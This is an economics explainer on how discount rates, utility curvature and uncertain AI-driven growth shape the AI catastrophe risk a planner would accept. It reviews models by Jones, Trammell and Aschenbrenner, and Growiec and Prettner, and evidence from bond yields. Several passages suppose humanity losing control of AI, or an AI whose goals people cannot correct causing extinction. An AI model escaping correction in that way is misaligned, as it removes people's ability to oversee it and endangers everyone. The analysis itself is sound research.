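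Some dangers do not have a fixed yearly rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, and step risk, which comes from each advance to a more powerful one. Gan takes an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which people have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI during 18 months of rapid progress. If that risk is spread evenly, the hazard is 7.7 percent a month.

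If developers took 36 months to make the same progress and all the danger were step risk, the hazard would fall to 3.9 percent a month and the total risk would still be 75 percent. If all the danger were state risk, the hazard would stay at 7.7 percent a month for twice as long and the total risk would rise to 94 percent. A yearly rate can represent step risk only for a given speed of progress, and the planner often has to choose that speed.

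### A hazard that depends on policy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also answers Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier version, because technology itself now creates the danger. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses what share of this, x, people do consume, and gives up the rest for safety. In the 2024 version, the hazard is

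h = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. If people stopped consuming more and put all further gains from technology into safety, the hazard would then fall.

At first the planner gives up nothing. People are poor enough to value extra consumption highly, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are richer, the planner starts to pay for safety, up to the point where the benefit of slightly more consumption equals the harm from the extra risk. From then on,

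h = C^(1-γ) / (β × V),

where C is consumption, γ is the curvature of utility and V is the expected value of humanity's future.

Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. Utility then has a ceiling, so V also stops growing, while C^(1-γ) shrinks towards zero as people get richer. The hazard falls exponentially, and the total risk over all future time is finite. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival because the yearly risks add up without limit. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero because consumption remains attractive enough for the planner to keep taking risks.

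In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, γ is 1.5, β is 2, α is 1, and both technological growth and ρ are 2 percent a year. The hazard is 0.1 percent today, peaks in about 25 years and eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself, but that chance would be zero if the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent forever.

A lower discount rate ρ makes the planner stricter by raising V, but it does not affect whether humanity can survive indefinitely. The condition on γ is more troubling because expert opinion lies close to the threshold. The median curvature in Drupp's survey was exactly 1, which makes eventual extinction certain, while Freeman and Groom's 1.25 makes indefinite survival possible. The difference is smaller over any finite period. With a γ of 1, a ρ of 0.5 percent and the other values unchanged, the hazard in year t approaches 0.25/t,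 and humanity would have a 56 percent chance of lasting from year 1,000 to year 10,000.

Growth is also necessary for survival in the model. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay at some positive level until it killed everyone. In a later version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that permanent stagnation can lower the risk from new experiments, but that some growth is still safer than none if existing technology poses any danger.

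These results depend on a planner who can buy safety and does so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, examines a world where no one tries to reduce the risk from AI, so the hazard rises with consumption. A γ above 1 makes the planner cautious there too, but the planner can only protect against the risk by rejecting the technology, and accepts very little risk from it.

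Leigh gives reasons to doubt that governments will act like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner. Future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection, and each country can leave others to pay for safety. In the 2024 illustration, if nobody paid for safety, the hazard would keep rising with technology at 2 percent a year. Humanity would then have a 73 percent chance of surviving the next century and a 7 percent chance of surviving the next two.

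## How does uncertain growth, including growth from AI, change the discount rate?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the planner knows how fast technology will advance, but real planners don't know this, and the prospect of advanced AI makes growth harder to forecast. Uncertainty about growth lowers the consumption discount rate. If the uncertainty lasts, it lowers the rate more for distant benefits than for near ones.

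### The precautionary effect

In the earlier comparison of a railway with a relief programme, uncertainty about consumption made a guaranteed pound worth 1.4 percent more on average, because an extra pound gained more value in the bad case than it lost in the good one. The planner should therefore accept a lower return on a safe investment. Economists call this the precautionary effect, because households with insecure incomes save more for the same reason.

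To turn this into a yearly rate, suppose the logarithm of consumption per person rises each year by a random amount that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the years are independent, total growth after t years, X, has mean μt and variance σ²t. The discount factor is the utility discount factor multiplied by the expected value of an extra pound:

e^(-ρt) × E[e^(-γX)] = e^(-ρt) × e^(-γμt + ½γ²σ²t).

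Taking logarithms and dividing by -t gives the discount rate:

r = ρ + γμ - ½γ²σ².

The last term is the precautionary effect, which lowers the discount rate. Independent shocks add the same amount of variance every year, so the term does not depend on t and the rate is the same at every horizon.

Ordinary fluctuations in growth lower the discount rate only slightly. *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth* (Gollier 2008) uses American data from 1889 to 1978, when yearly consumption growth had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. This variation lowers the rate by 0.06 percentage points at a curvature of 1 and 0.26 points at a curvature of 2.

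### Uncertainty that lasts

The rate does fall with the horizon if nobody knows the average growth rate, μ. In an example from Cropper and colleagues, μ is either 1 or 3 percent forever, with equal odds. The curvature is 2, the utility discount rate is zero, and yearly shocks to growth are as large as in American data. The discount rate starts at 3.7 percent and falls to 2 percent after 300 years. If μ were known to be 2 percent, the rate would stay at 3.7 percent.

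Whether growth averages 1% or 3% matters little over one year compared with the economy's normal ups and downs, but over a century it determines whether the world becomes nearly three times or about twenty times as rich as today. More generally, Gollier (2016) proves in *Evaluation of long-dated assets* that lasting uncertainty about growth leaves the discount rate for the very near future unchanged and lowers it for later dates. The same is true if the planner is unsure how volatile the economy is or how often it collapses.

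The discount rate does not fall much over time if changes in growth persist for only a few years. In American estimates, about 30 percent of a year's deviation from average growth carries over into the next year. With that much persistence, the precautionary effect in Gollier's 2008 formula is about twice as large in the long run as in the short run, but it is still small.

One country's history may also understate the uncertainty about its future growth. Gollier's *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting* uses the growth records of 190 countries from 1969 to 2010 and arrives at a discount rate of about 0.7 percent for horizons beyond 40 years. This assumes that the range of growth across countries shows what could happen to any one of them, which is a strong assumption for a rich, stable economy but perhaps less so for one that AI is about to change.

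### When growth might be 1 or 10 percent

Suppose consumption per person will grow forever at either 1 percent a year, if AI does little for living standards, or 10 percent, if AI speeds up growth. The two cases are equally likely, the curvature of utility is 1 and the utility discount rate is 0.5 percent. The Ramsey rate is then 1.5 percent with slow growth and 10.5 percent with fast growth. At the mean growth rate of 5.5 percent, it is 6 percent.

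| Years from now | Average discount factor | Certainty-equivalent rate | Forward rate | Discount factor at a constant 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.605 | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.380 | 3.9% | 2.4% | 0.223 |
| 50 | 0.239 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.112 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.002 |

The averaging works as it did for Weitzman's interest rates. In 50 years people will be 148 times as rich as today if growth is fast, and 1.6 times as rich if it is slow. An extra pound will be worth 90 times as much to them if growth is slow, so the slow case accounts for 99 percent of the pound's expected value. A guaranteed £1 million in 50 years is worth £239,000 today, but a planner who used mean growth would value it at only £50,000.

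Even a planner who is fairly confident of an AI boom should be careful about discounting safe benefits heavily. With a 90 percent chance of fast growth, the discount rate at mean growth would be 9.6 percent, but the forward rate at year 50 would be only 2.3 percent.

The opposite happens to a project that pays off mainly if AI succeeds. If its benefits rise in proportion to consumption (a beta of 1), the right discount rate for its expected benefits rises from 6 percent at the start to 9.1 percent for a benefit 50 years away. Most of those benefits would come in the fast world, where people hardly need them. In Gollier's 2016 paper, lasting uncertainty usually lowers the discount rate only for projects whose beta is less than half the curvature. A flood barrier that is equally useful in both worlds meets that condition, but a new airport might not.

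These schedules apply only to decisions made before anyone knows the true growth rate. If growth were 10 percent, the planner would notice within a few years and switch to a discount rate of 10.5 percent.

### Should interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction should raise long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon, and when saving falls, borrowers must offer higher interest rates. With a curvature of 1 and a utility rate of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. An extinction hazard adds directly to the utility rate.

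In their essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same three economists pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Their evidence supports a loose link between expected growth and real interest rates. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected consumption growth was associated with a ten-year real rate 0.65 points higher. The figure was only 0.19 points in a larger sample, where they had to estimate real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. When they compared changes instead of levels, a one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation. As of the 2023 draft,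 they had not finished a planned test of cause and effect using news about patents.

For extinction, they rely mostly on evidence about individual deaths. In Malawi, for example, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more and spend more on education. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die soon. Growiec and Prettner's comparison of death with extinction suggests that a danger to everyone could have a stronger effect.

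Chow and colleagues also list exceptions. Growth might not raise interest rates if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or if new goods keep an extra pound valuable however rich people become. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases. The precautionary effect could also lower rates if AI made future consumption much more uncertain.

The averaging in the table points to another limit. Suppose investors see a chance p that a pound in year T will be worth nothing to them, because they will be dead or almost infinitely rich, and expect no change otherwise. The yield on a safe bond that matures in year T then rises by

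-ln(1 - p) / T.

A 20 percent chance of such an outcome within 30 years raises a 30-year real yield by only 0.74 percentage points. Low long-term rates in 2023 were therefore strong evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they gave it no serious chance.

### When AI enriches some and displaces others

All these calculations assume that everyone shares in growth. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Chen considers a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share going to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by a quarter, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If households began with 70 percent of all consumption, as in one version of the model, consumption by the owners of private AI companies more than triples.

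With a curvature of 1.25, an extra pound would then be worth 1.43 times as much as before to an ordinary household, but a planner who looked only at average consumption would think it was worth 0.60 times as much. A 1 percent yearly chance of this event should lower the discount rate for benefits to households by about 0.4 points, but the planner would raise it by about the same amount. At the curvature of 4 that Chen uses, the rate should fall by 2.1 points, but the planner would raise it by 0.8 points.

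AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper from his outline, and he warns that its proposition about when households would block AI is incorrect as written. The calculation here depends only on the assumption that ordinary households lose while the economy grows, not on that proposition. Nobody knows how likely that is. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, notes that American workers' share of income is the lowest on record by some measures. This is consistent with the assumption but does not show that AI is the cause.

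The right discount rate also depends on what governments do with the gains. In a more extreme version, total consumption rises tenfold but ordinary households still end up with half what they had. Chen calculates that a 30 percent tax on the owners' consumption, paid to households, would leave them 3.5 times as rich as before, even if 27 percent of the money were wasted. An extra pound would then be worth less to them, so the usual reason for discounting it would apply again.

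Unequal gains also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. In the model of *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Shares would have to return over 20 percentage points more than safe assets. Bond yields would then be a poor guide to expected growth.

### What interest rates have done

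American real interest rates have risen since 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it were about one percentage point higher by 2025 than in 2020, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. Long-term rates rose further in 2026. The 30-year real yield was around 3 percent in August, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson (2026) in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*.

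By early October the nominal 10-year yield had reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year yields since February came from higher real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

A real yield of 3 percent is consistent with very different expectations about growth. With a curvature of 1 and a utility rate of 0.5 percent, investors could be certain of 2.5 percent growth, or they could see a 39 percent chance of 10 percent growth and otherwise expect 1 percent. Yields were also about this high 18 years ago, when hardly anyone expected AI to transform the economy.

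Heavy borrowing may also help explain the rise in interest rates, since it can push them up whether or not the investment it pays for succeeds. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the American government was running a deficit of about 6 percent of national income. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in Treasury yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, but considered inflation and government deficits the main causes.

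Studies of how markets react to AI news do not suggest that it has raised interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led the public to forecast an earlier arrival of general AI.

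In a simple model with a curvature of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited wealth, by 0.098 points. The growth explanation is hard to believe because 30 releases would together cut expected growth by nearly 1.5 points, unless other news reversed the effect.

Alternatively, AI might shift wealth to people who save more or, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes, make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

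Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the natural rate in the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Over the whole period the rate rose by about one point, which they call a puzzle. Their result does not support the idea that AI contributed to the rise, but AI could still have done so, because their method would miss expectations that built up slowly between releases.

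In mid-October, a scare about AI moved yields again, lowering the 10-year yield to 5.10 percent in a day. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) linked the fall to fears about growth. The theory of Chow and colleagues would predict a rise if investors had mainly feared extinction.

### How far current growth is from these scenarios

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The growth figure is high for a rich country, but it covers only one quarter and includes spending on data centres, which nobody consumes. The productivity figure is closer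 to what we need to set a discount rate, because living standards cannot rise much faster than output per hour for long unless people work more or save less.

The table compares it with slower and faster growth, again with a curvature of 1 and a utility rate of 0.5 percent. The last row takes the rate of world output growth that Chow and colleagues use to define a successful AI transformation and treats it as growth in consumption per person.

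| Scenario | Growth per year | Time to double | Consumption in 50 years, as a multiple of today's | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British survey forecast for the next century | 1% | 69 years | 1.6 | 1.5% |
| Recent American growth in output per hour | 2.1% | 33 years | 2.9 | 2.6% |
| Fast growth in the AI example | 10% | 7 years | 148 | 10.5% |
| AI transformation as Chow and colleagues define it | 30% | 2.3 years | 3.3 million | 30.5% |

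Official figures do not yet show anything like the last two rows. That is weak evidence about the next few decades, because most forecasts of explosive growth depend on machines doing nearly all kinds of work, which they do not yet do. Until they do, a planner has to give weight to several rows, and the row with the slowest growth will count most for guaranteed benefits in the distant future.

### Extra pounds and future lives

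At a discount rate of 10.5 percent, an extra pound in 50 years would be worth half a penny today, but a person's life in 50 years would not be discounted at that rate. In the sum of welfare over whole futures, a life-year at time t has a weight of e^(-ρt), where ρ is the utility discount rate. If ρ is 0.5 percent, the weight in 50 years is 78 percent, whether the economy grows at 1 percent or 10 percent.

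Growth makes each of those life-years more valuable. With Jones's utility function and a curvature of 1, a year of life is worth 6 units today, and in 50 years it would be worth 6.5 units in the slow world and 11 in the fast one. Discounting at ρ reduces these values to 5.1 and 8.6 units, respectively. Extinction would therefore destroy more value in the fast world, even though the consumption discount rate would be seven times as high there.

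An analyst can get the same answer with the consumption rate, but only by letting the money value of a life-year rise with income. In the fast world, a year of life in 50 years would be worth 11 times a year's consumption at that date, or about 1,630 times a year's consumption today. Discounting that at 10.5 percent gives 8.6 units, as before. Discounting today's value of 6 at the same rate would give 0.03 units, about 270 times too small.

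## How much AI catastrophe risk do economic models accept at a known discount rate?

A planner who weights future lives at the utility discount rate, ρ, can work out how large a risk of extinction the benefits of AI would justify. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the journal version of his 2023 paper, contains two models for calculating this risk. In the simpler model, ρ has no effect on the acceptable risk. In the other, lowering ρ can either cut the acceptable risk by more than half or triple it, depending on how AI benefits people.

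### Running AI for a limited time

In Jones's simpler model, the planner chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries an extinction hazard h. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is

e^(-hT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

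The population N and the discount rate ρ multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T. Running the AI for one more year gains each person g × u′(c) × c in every later year, and it loses u(c) in every later year with probability h. The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g / h.

The left side, the value of a life-year, starts at about 6 years of consumption and rises with income. Jones assumes 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual hazard, so the planner runs the AI until a life-year is worth 10 years of consumption.

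| Curvature γ | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With a hazard of 2 percent, g/h is only 5. A life-year is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the curvature. The decision changes at a hazard of 1.67 percent, which is between the values of 1 and 2 percent that Jones says he made up.

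Logarithmic utility (curvature γ = 1) gives strange results when AI is safer. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the planner would run the AI for 940 years and accept a total risk of 61 percent, while consumption grew by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰. With the same hazard and γ = 2, the planner would stop after 27 years, with a total risk of 2.6 percent. The high tolerance for risk at γ = 1 therefore depends on people still gaining from extra consumption when they are already many orders of magnitude richer than today.

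The acceptable risk also depends on income. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a life-year at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. A planner acting for such people would run the AI for about five years even at the 2 percent hazard, accepting a total risk of 10 percent. Jones also warns in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, that AI entrepreneurs "may not have the average person's risk tolerance".

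The discount rate cancels out only because the model assumes that consumption never grows again once the AI stops running. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online commentary for effective altruists, instead assumes that ordinary growth of 2 percent continues outside the AI period and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, these changes reduce the best running time from 37 years to 15.

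In this version the planner needs to know ρ. If utility is exactly logarithmic and ordinary growth is g₀, the planner stops when

v(c) = (g - g₀)/h - g₀/ρ.

With a hazard of 1 percent a year, a planner whose ρ is 4 percent runs the AI for 15 years and accepts a 14 percent risk of catastrophe. At a ρ of 2 percent, the planner runs it for 10 years and accepts a 9.5 percent risk, and at 1 percent the planner never starts it. A planner with a lower ρ accepts less risk because they give more weight to later lives, which a catastrophe would end. Ordinary growth keeps making those lives better, while a burst of growth from AI adds only a fixed amount to everyone's later utility.

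### Adopting AI permanently

In Jones's fuller model, the choice is between adopting AI forever and never adopting it. Consumption grows at a constant rate g. People are born at a rate b and die at a rate m. Adoption carries a single risk, δ, that everyone dies at once.

Because the population grows at b - m, total wellbeing loses weight at a rate of D = ρ - b + m when consumption is constant. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is above 1, welfare per person alive today is

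U = ū/D - 1/[(γ - 1) × (D + (γ - 1)g)].

The first term is the value of the future if everyone always lived at the utility ceiling, ū. The second term subtracts the shortfall from that ceiling, and faster growth makes this shortfall smaller. The cutoff is 1 - U(without)/U(with), as before.

Jones sets v at 6, ρ - b at 1 percent and the death rate at 1 percent, so D is 2 percent. Growth is 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it. At a curvature of 2, the ceiling ū is 7, and the calculation is short:

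U(without) = 7/0.02 - 1/0.04 = 325

U(with) = 7/0.02 - 1/0.12 = 341.7

δ* = 1 - 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent.

The next table adds the possibilities that AI makes consumption infinite immediately and that it halves the death rate. Jones did not calculate the row for a curvature of 1.25, Freeman and Groom's value, but it follows from his formula.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
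|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When the curvature of utility (γ) is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10 percent growth, because people soon get close to the upper limit on utility either way. When γ is near 1, infinite wealth is vastly better, and at exactly 1 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

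At high curvatures, halving the death rate has a much larger effect than added wealth, because extra years of life don't run into the utility ceiling. It reduces D from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a future of constant wellbeing a third more valuable and would by itself justify a risk of 25 percent. Later slides by Jones (2025) describe the trade-off as one between each person dying from cancer and dying from AI.

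The planner in this model counts years of life regardless of who lives them. Only the difference between births and deaths enters the formula, so if births fell as much as deaths, the population would be unchanged and the cutoff would return to 4.9 percent. The 29 percent figure therefore assumes that longer lives mean more people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), changes this part of the model. If AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent, the cutoff rises to 52 percent. If each additional person also counts for less as the population grows, the cutoff can fall to 8 percent.

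The formula can also be read without this dependence on births, as describing a planner who cares only about people alive today, with b at zero and ρ at 1 percent. D is again 2 percent, and all the cutoffs stay the same. The 29 percent is then easier to defend, because the people who take the gamble are the ones who could live longer, but the planner gives later generations no weight.

### Why patience can push the cutoff either way

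Jones next lowers ρ - b from 1 percent to -0.45 percent for the case where AI brings infinite consumption. At a curvature of 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on deaths. If AI also halves deaths, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

A negative value does not require a negative discount rate. If annual births equal 1 percent of the population, enough to replace the people who would die without AI, ρ is 2 percent in Jones's original setting and 0.55 percent in his lower one. The lower figure is close to the median in Drupp's survey of economists.

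The results are opposite because lowering ρ raises the cutoff if AI's share of welfare grows over time and lowers it if that share shrinks. The share for each future year is the welfare that successful AI would add, divided by total welfare in that year if AI succeeds. The cutoff is an average of these yearly shares, with each year weighted by its discounted total welfare, so lowering ρ shifts weight to later years. If the share is the same every year, ρ doesn't affect the cutoff.

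Here are the shares when AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent.

| Years from now | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 2, with half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 6.8% | 11% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.2% | 26% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.9% | 41% |
| 200 | 62% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 500 | 71% | Under 0.001% | 92% |

With logarithmic utility, the welfare lead of people in the fast-growing world keeps widening. With a curvature of 2, that lead lasts only a century or two, because ordinary growth eventually brings everyone close to the ceiling on utility. In that case, AI only brings forward a good life that later generations would have had anyway, while extinction would take it from all of them. If AI halves deaths, its benefit doesn't fade in this way, because the population with AI keeps growing relative to the population without it.

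The cutoffs follow, again with 1 percent of the population born each year.

| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 2, with half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% | 5.7% | 15% |
| 2% | 36% | 17% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 14% | 2.2% | Any risk below 100% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 5% | 0.5% | Any risk below 100% |

At Freeman and Groom's curvature of 1.25, the cutoff peaks at a ρ of about 1.5 percent and changes little between 2 and 0.5 percent, so a planner who accepts that curvature doesn't need to settle on an exact ρ within that range. The choice of ρ matters more at a curvature of 1 or 2, and lowering it moves the cutoff in opposite directions at those two values.

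The result in the last column is questionable because it assumes that the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever. That growth exactly offsets discounting at a ρ of 0.5 percent, which makes the total infinite, so the planner accepts any risk. After 5,000 years of such growth, there would be about 70 billion people for every person alive today.

Jones argues that endless population growth is not essential to his point. In a second example, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population then doubles once, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still a very large risk, but it is far below 91 percent because the population does not grow without limit. A planner who counts only people alive today and lowers ρ to zero would accept a risk of up to 52 percent at a curvature of 2.

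### Immediate and delayed extinction

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* covers a wider range of discount rates and also considers later extinction. Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI takes over economic decisions and growth is much faster. They first assume that AI will certainly cause extinction after a period of fast growth, and calculate how late extinction must come for a planner to still prefer AI. They then calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept. The table gives their results for growth of 30 percent.

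| ρ | Immediate risk accepted, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 6,551 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% | 85 years | 613 years | 1,186 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% | 30 years | 118 years | 225 years |

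The paper's text misstates the acceptable immediate risk at a ρ of 3 percent and a curvature of 1.5 as 0.0028 percent. The paper's table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent, and the later discussion uses the correct figure.

Growiec and Prettner also write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their results support this at a curvature of 1, where the accepted risk rises from 34 to 88 percent as ρ falls. At higher curvatures, the accepted risk drops as ρ falls, to less than a third of its starting value at 1.5 and about a sixth at 2. Jones's model shows the same pattern for the same reason.

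When extinction is certain but delayed, a more patient planner is stricter at every curvature, because the loss comes after the benefits and a lower ρ gives it more weight. At the higher curvatures, the extinction dates the planner will accept follow almost exactly from the immediate risks it will accept. At a ρ of 3 percent and a curvature of 1.5, for example, the planner will give up 0.28 percent of the value of the future in return for AI. The years after year 196 hold 0.28 percent of that value, so losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

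Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts with good goals but that people cannot correct if those goals later prove harmful. At a ρ of 3 percent, their planner accepts a 1.2 percent chance that such an AI causes extinction after 50 years, over four times the chance of immediate extinction it accepts. At a ρ of 0.2 percent, the 50-year delay hardly matters, and the planner accepts only a 0.085 percent chance.

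The planner also accepts less risk at a lower discount rate when the danger never ends, because a patient planner cares about more of the years in which a catastrophe could happen. In one scenario, the yearly hazard rises with consumption towards an upper limit. At a curvature of 1, the planner accepts a limit of 1.7 percent a year when ρ is 3 percent, but only 0.4 percent a year when ρ is 0.2 percent.

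### Why the two papers disagree so much

At a utility curvature of 2, the planner in Jones's model accepts a risk of several percent, while the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts about one in 90,000. The two models use different growth rates, but most of the difference in accepted risk comes from how the planners value being alive.

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses the utility function

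u(C) = (C^(1-γ) - 1) / (1 - γ),

which equals zero when C is 1. Death also has a utility of zero, so a person with a consumption of 1 is no better off alive than dead. Growiec and Prettner describe this as a subsistence level. The number they use for today's consumption therefore determines how much today's lives are worth.

The paper does not state that number, but its results imply it. At a curvature of 1, a ρ of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, the accepted risk of 0.4536 must equal

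(0.30 - 0.0175) / (0.03 × log C₀ + 0.30).

This gives a C₀ of about 47,000, which also reproduces their results at curvatures of 1.5 and 2. C₀ appears to be consumption per person in dollars, since Jones puts the American figure at around $40,000. If so, the subsistence level is one dollar a year.

With logarithmic utility, the choice of unit has little effect, because the logarithm of 47,000 is only 10.8. At higher curvatures, the effect is very large. The next table shows the value of a life-year that their function implies, and their cutoffs recalculated with Jones's value of 6. Growth is 30 percent and ρ is 3 percent throughout.

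| Curvature γ | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

At a curvature of 2, a year of life would be worth about $2.2 billion, compared with the usual American estimate of about $250,000. Jones avoids this problem by choosing a new ū for every curvature so that a life-year is always worth 6 years of consumption today. Applying the same correction to Growiec and Prettner's preferred case raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 to 16 percent and moves the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from year 196 to year 63. The 16 percent figure is about the mean estimate of AI catastrophe in Grace's survey of researchers. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner should reject AI unless it is "almost" completely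 safe therefore depends mainly on the unit of consumption.

Reasonable disagreement about the value of life has a much smaller effect. For infinite consumption with no change in deaths, Jones derives

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ - 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ - 1)g₀/D].

At a curvature of 2, the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent. If a life-year were worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, the cutoff would be 3.8 percent, and if it were worth 3, 12.5 percent.

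The right curvature is harder to determine. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that curvature also determines how fast the value of life rises with income. With a curvature of γ, a 1 percent rise in income should raise the value of a life by γ + 1/v percent. Studies find a rise of about 0.5 to 1 percent, which implies a curvature between 0.3 and 0.8, lower than any value Jones uses. At a curvature of 0.7, with his other assumptions, the value of a future with 10 percent growth is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

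However, Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1 because most of the estimates they cite from individual behaviour are above 1. They admit that a single number has to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how they treat a risk to everyone, and that nobody knows whether the two are related. All these estimates also come from people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so they cannot show whether utility has a ceiling at a hundred or a million times today's consumption. The cutoffs for infinite growth depend on whether it has one.

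### Is extinction worse than everyone's deaths added up?

In both papers, the planner's loss from extinction is the welfare of everyone who would otherwise have lived, including later generations. This leaves out anything else that would end with humanity, and Lashkari's discussion raises the question of whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

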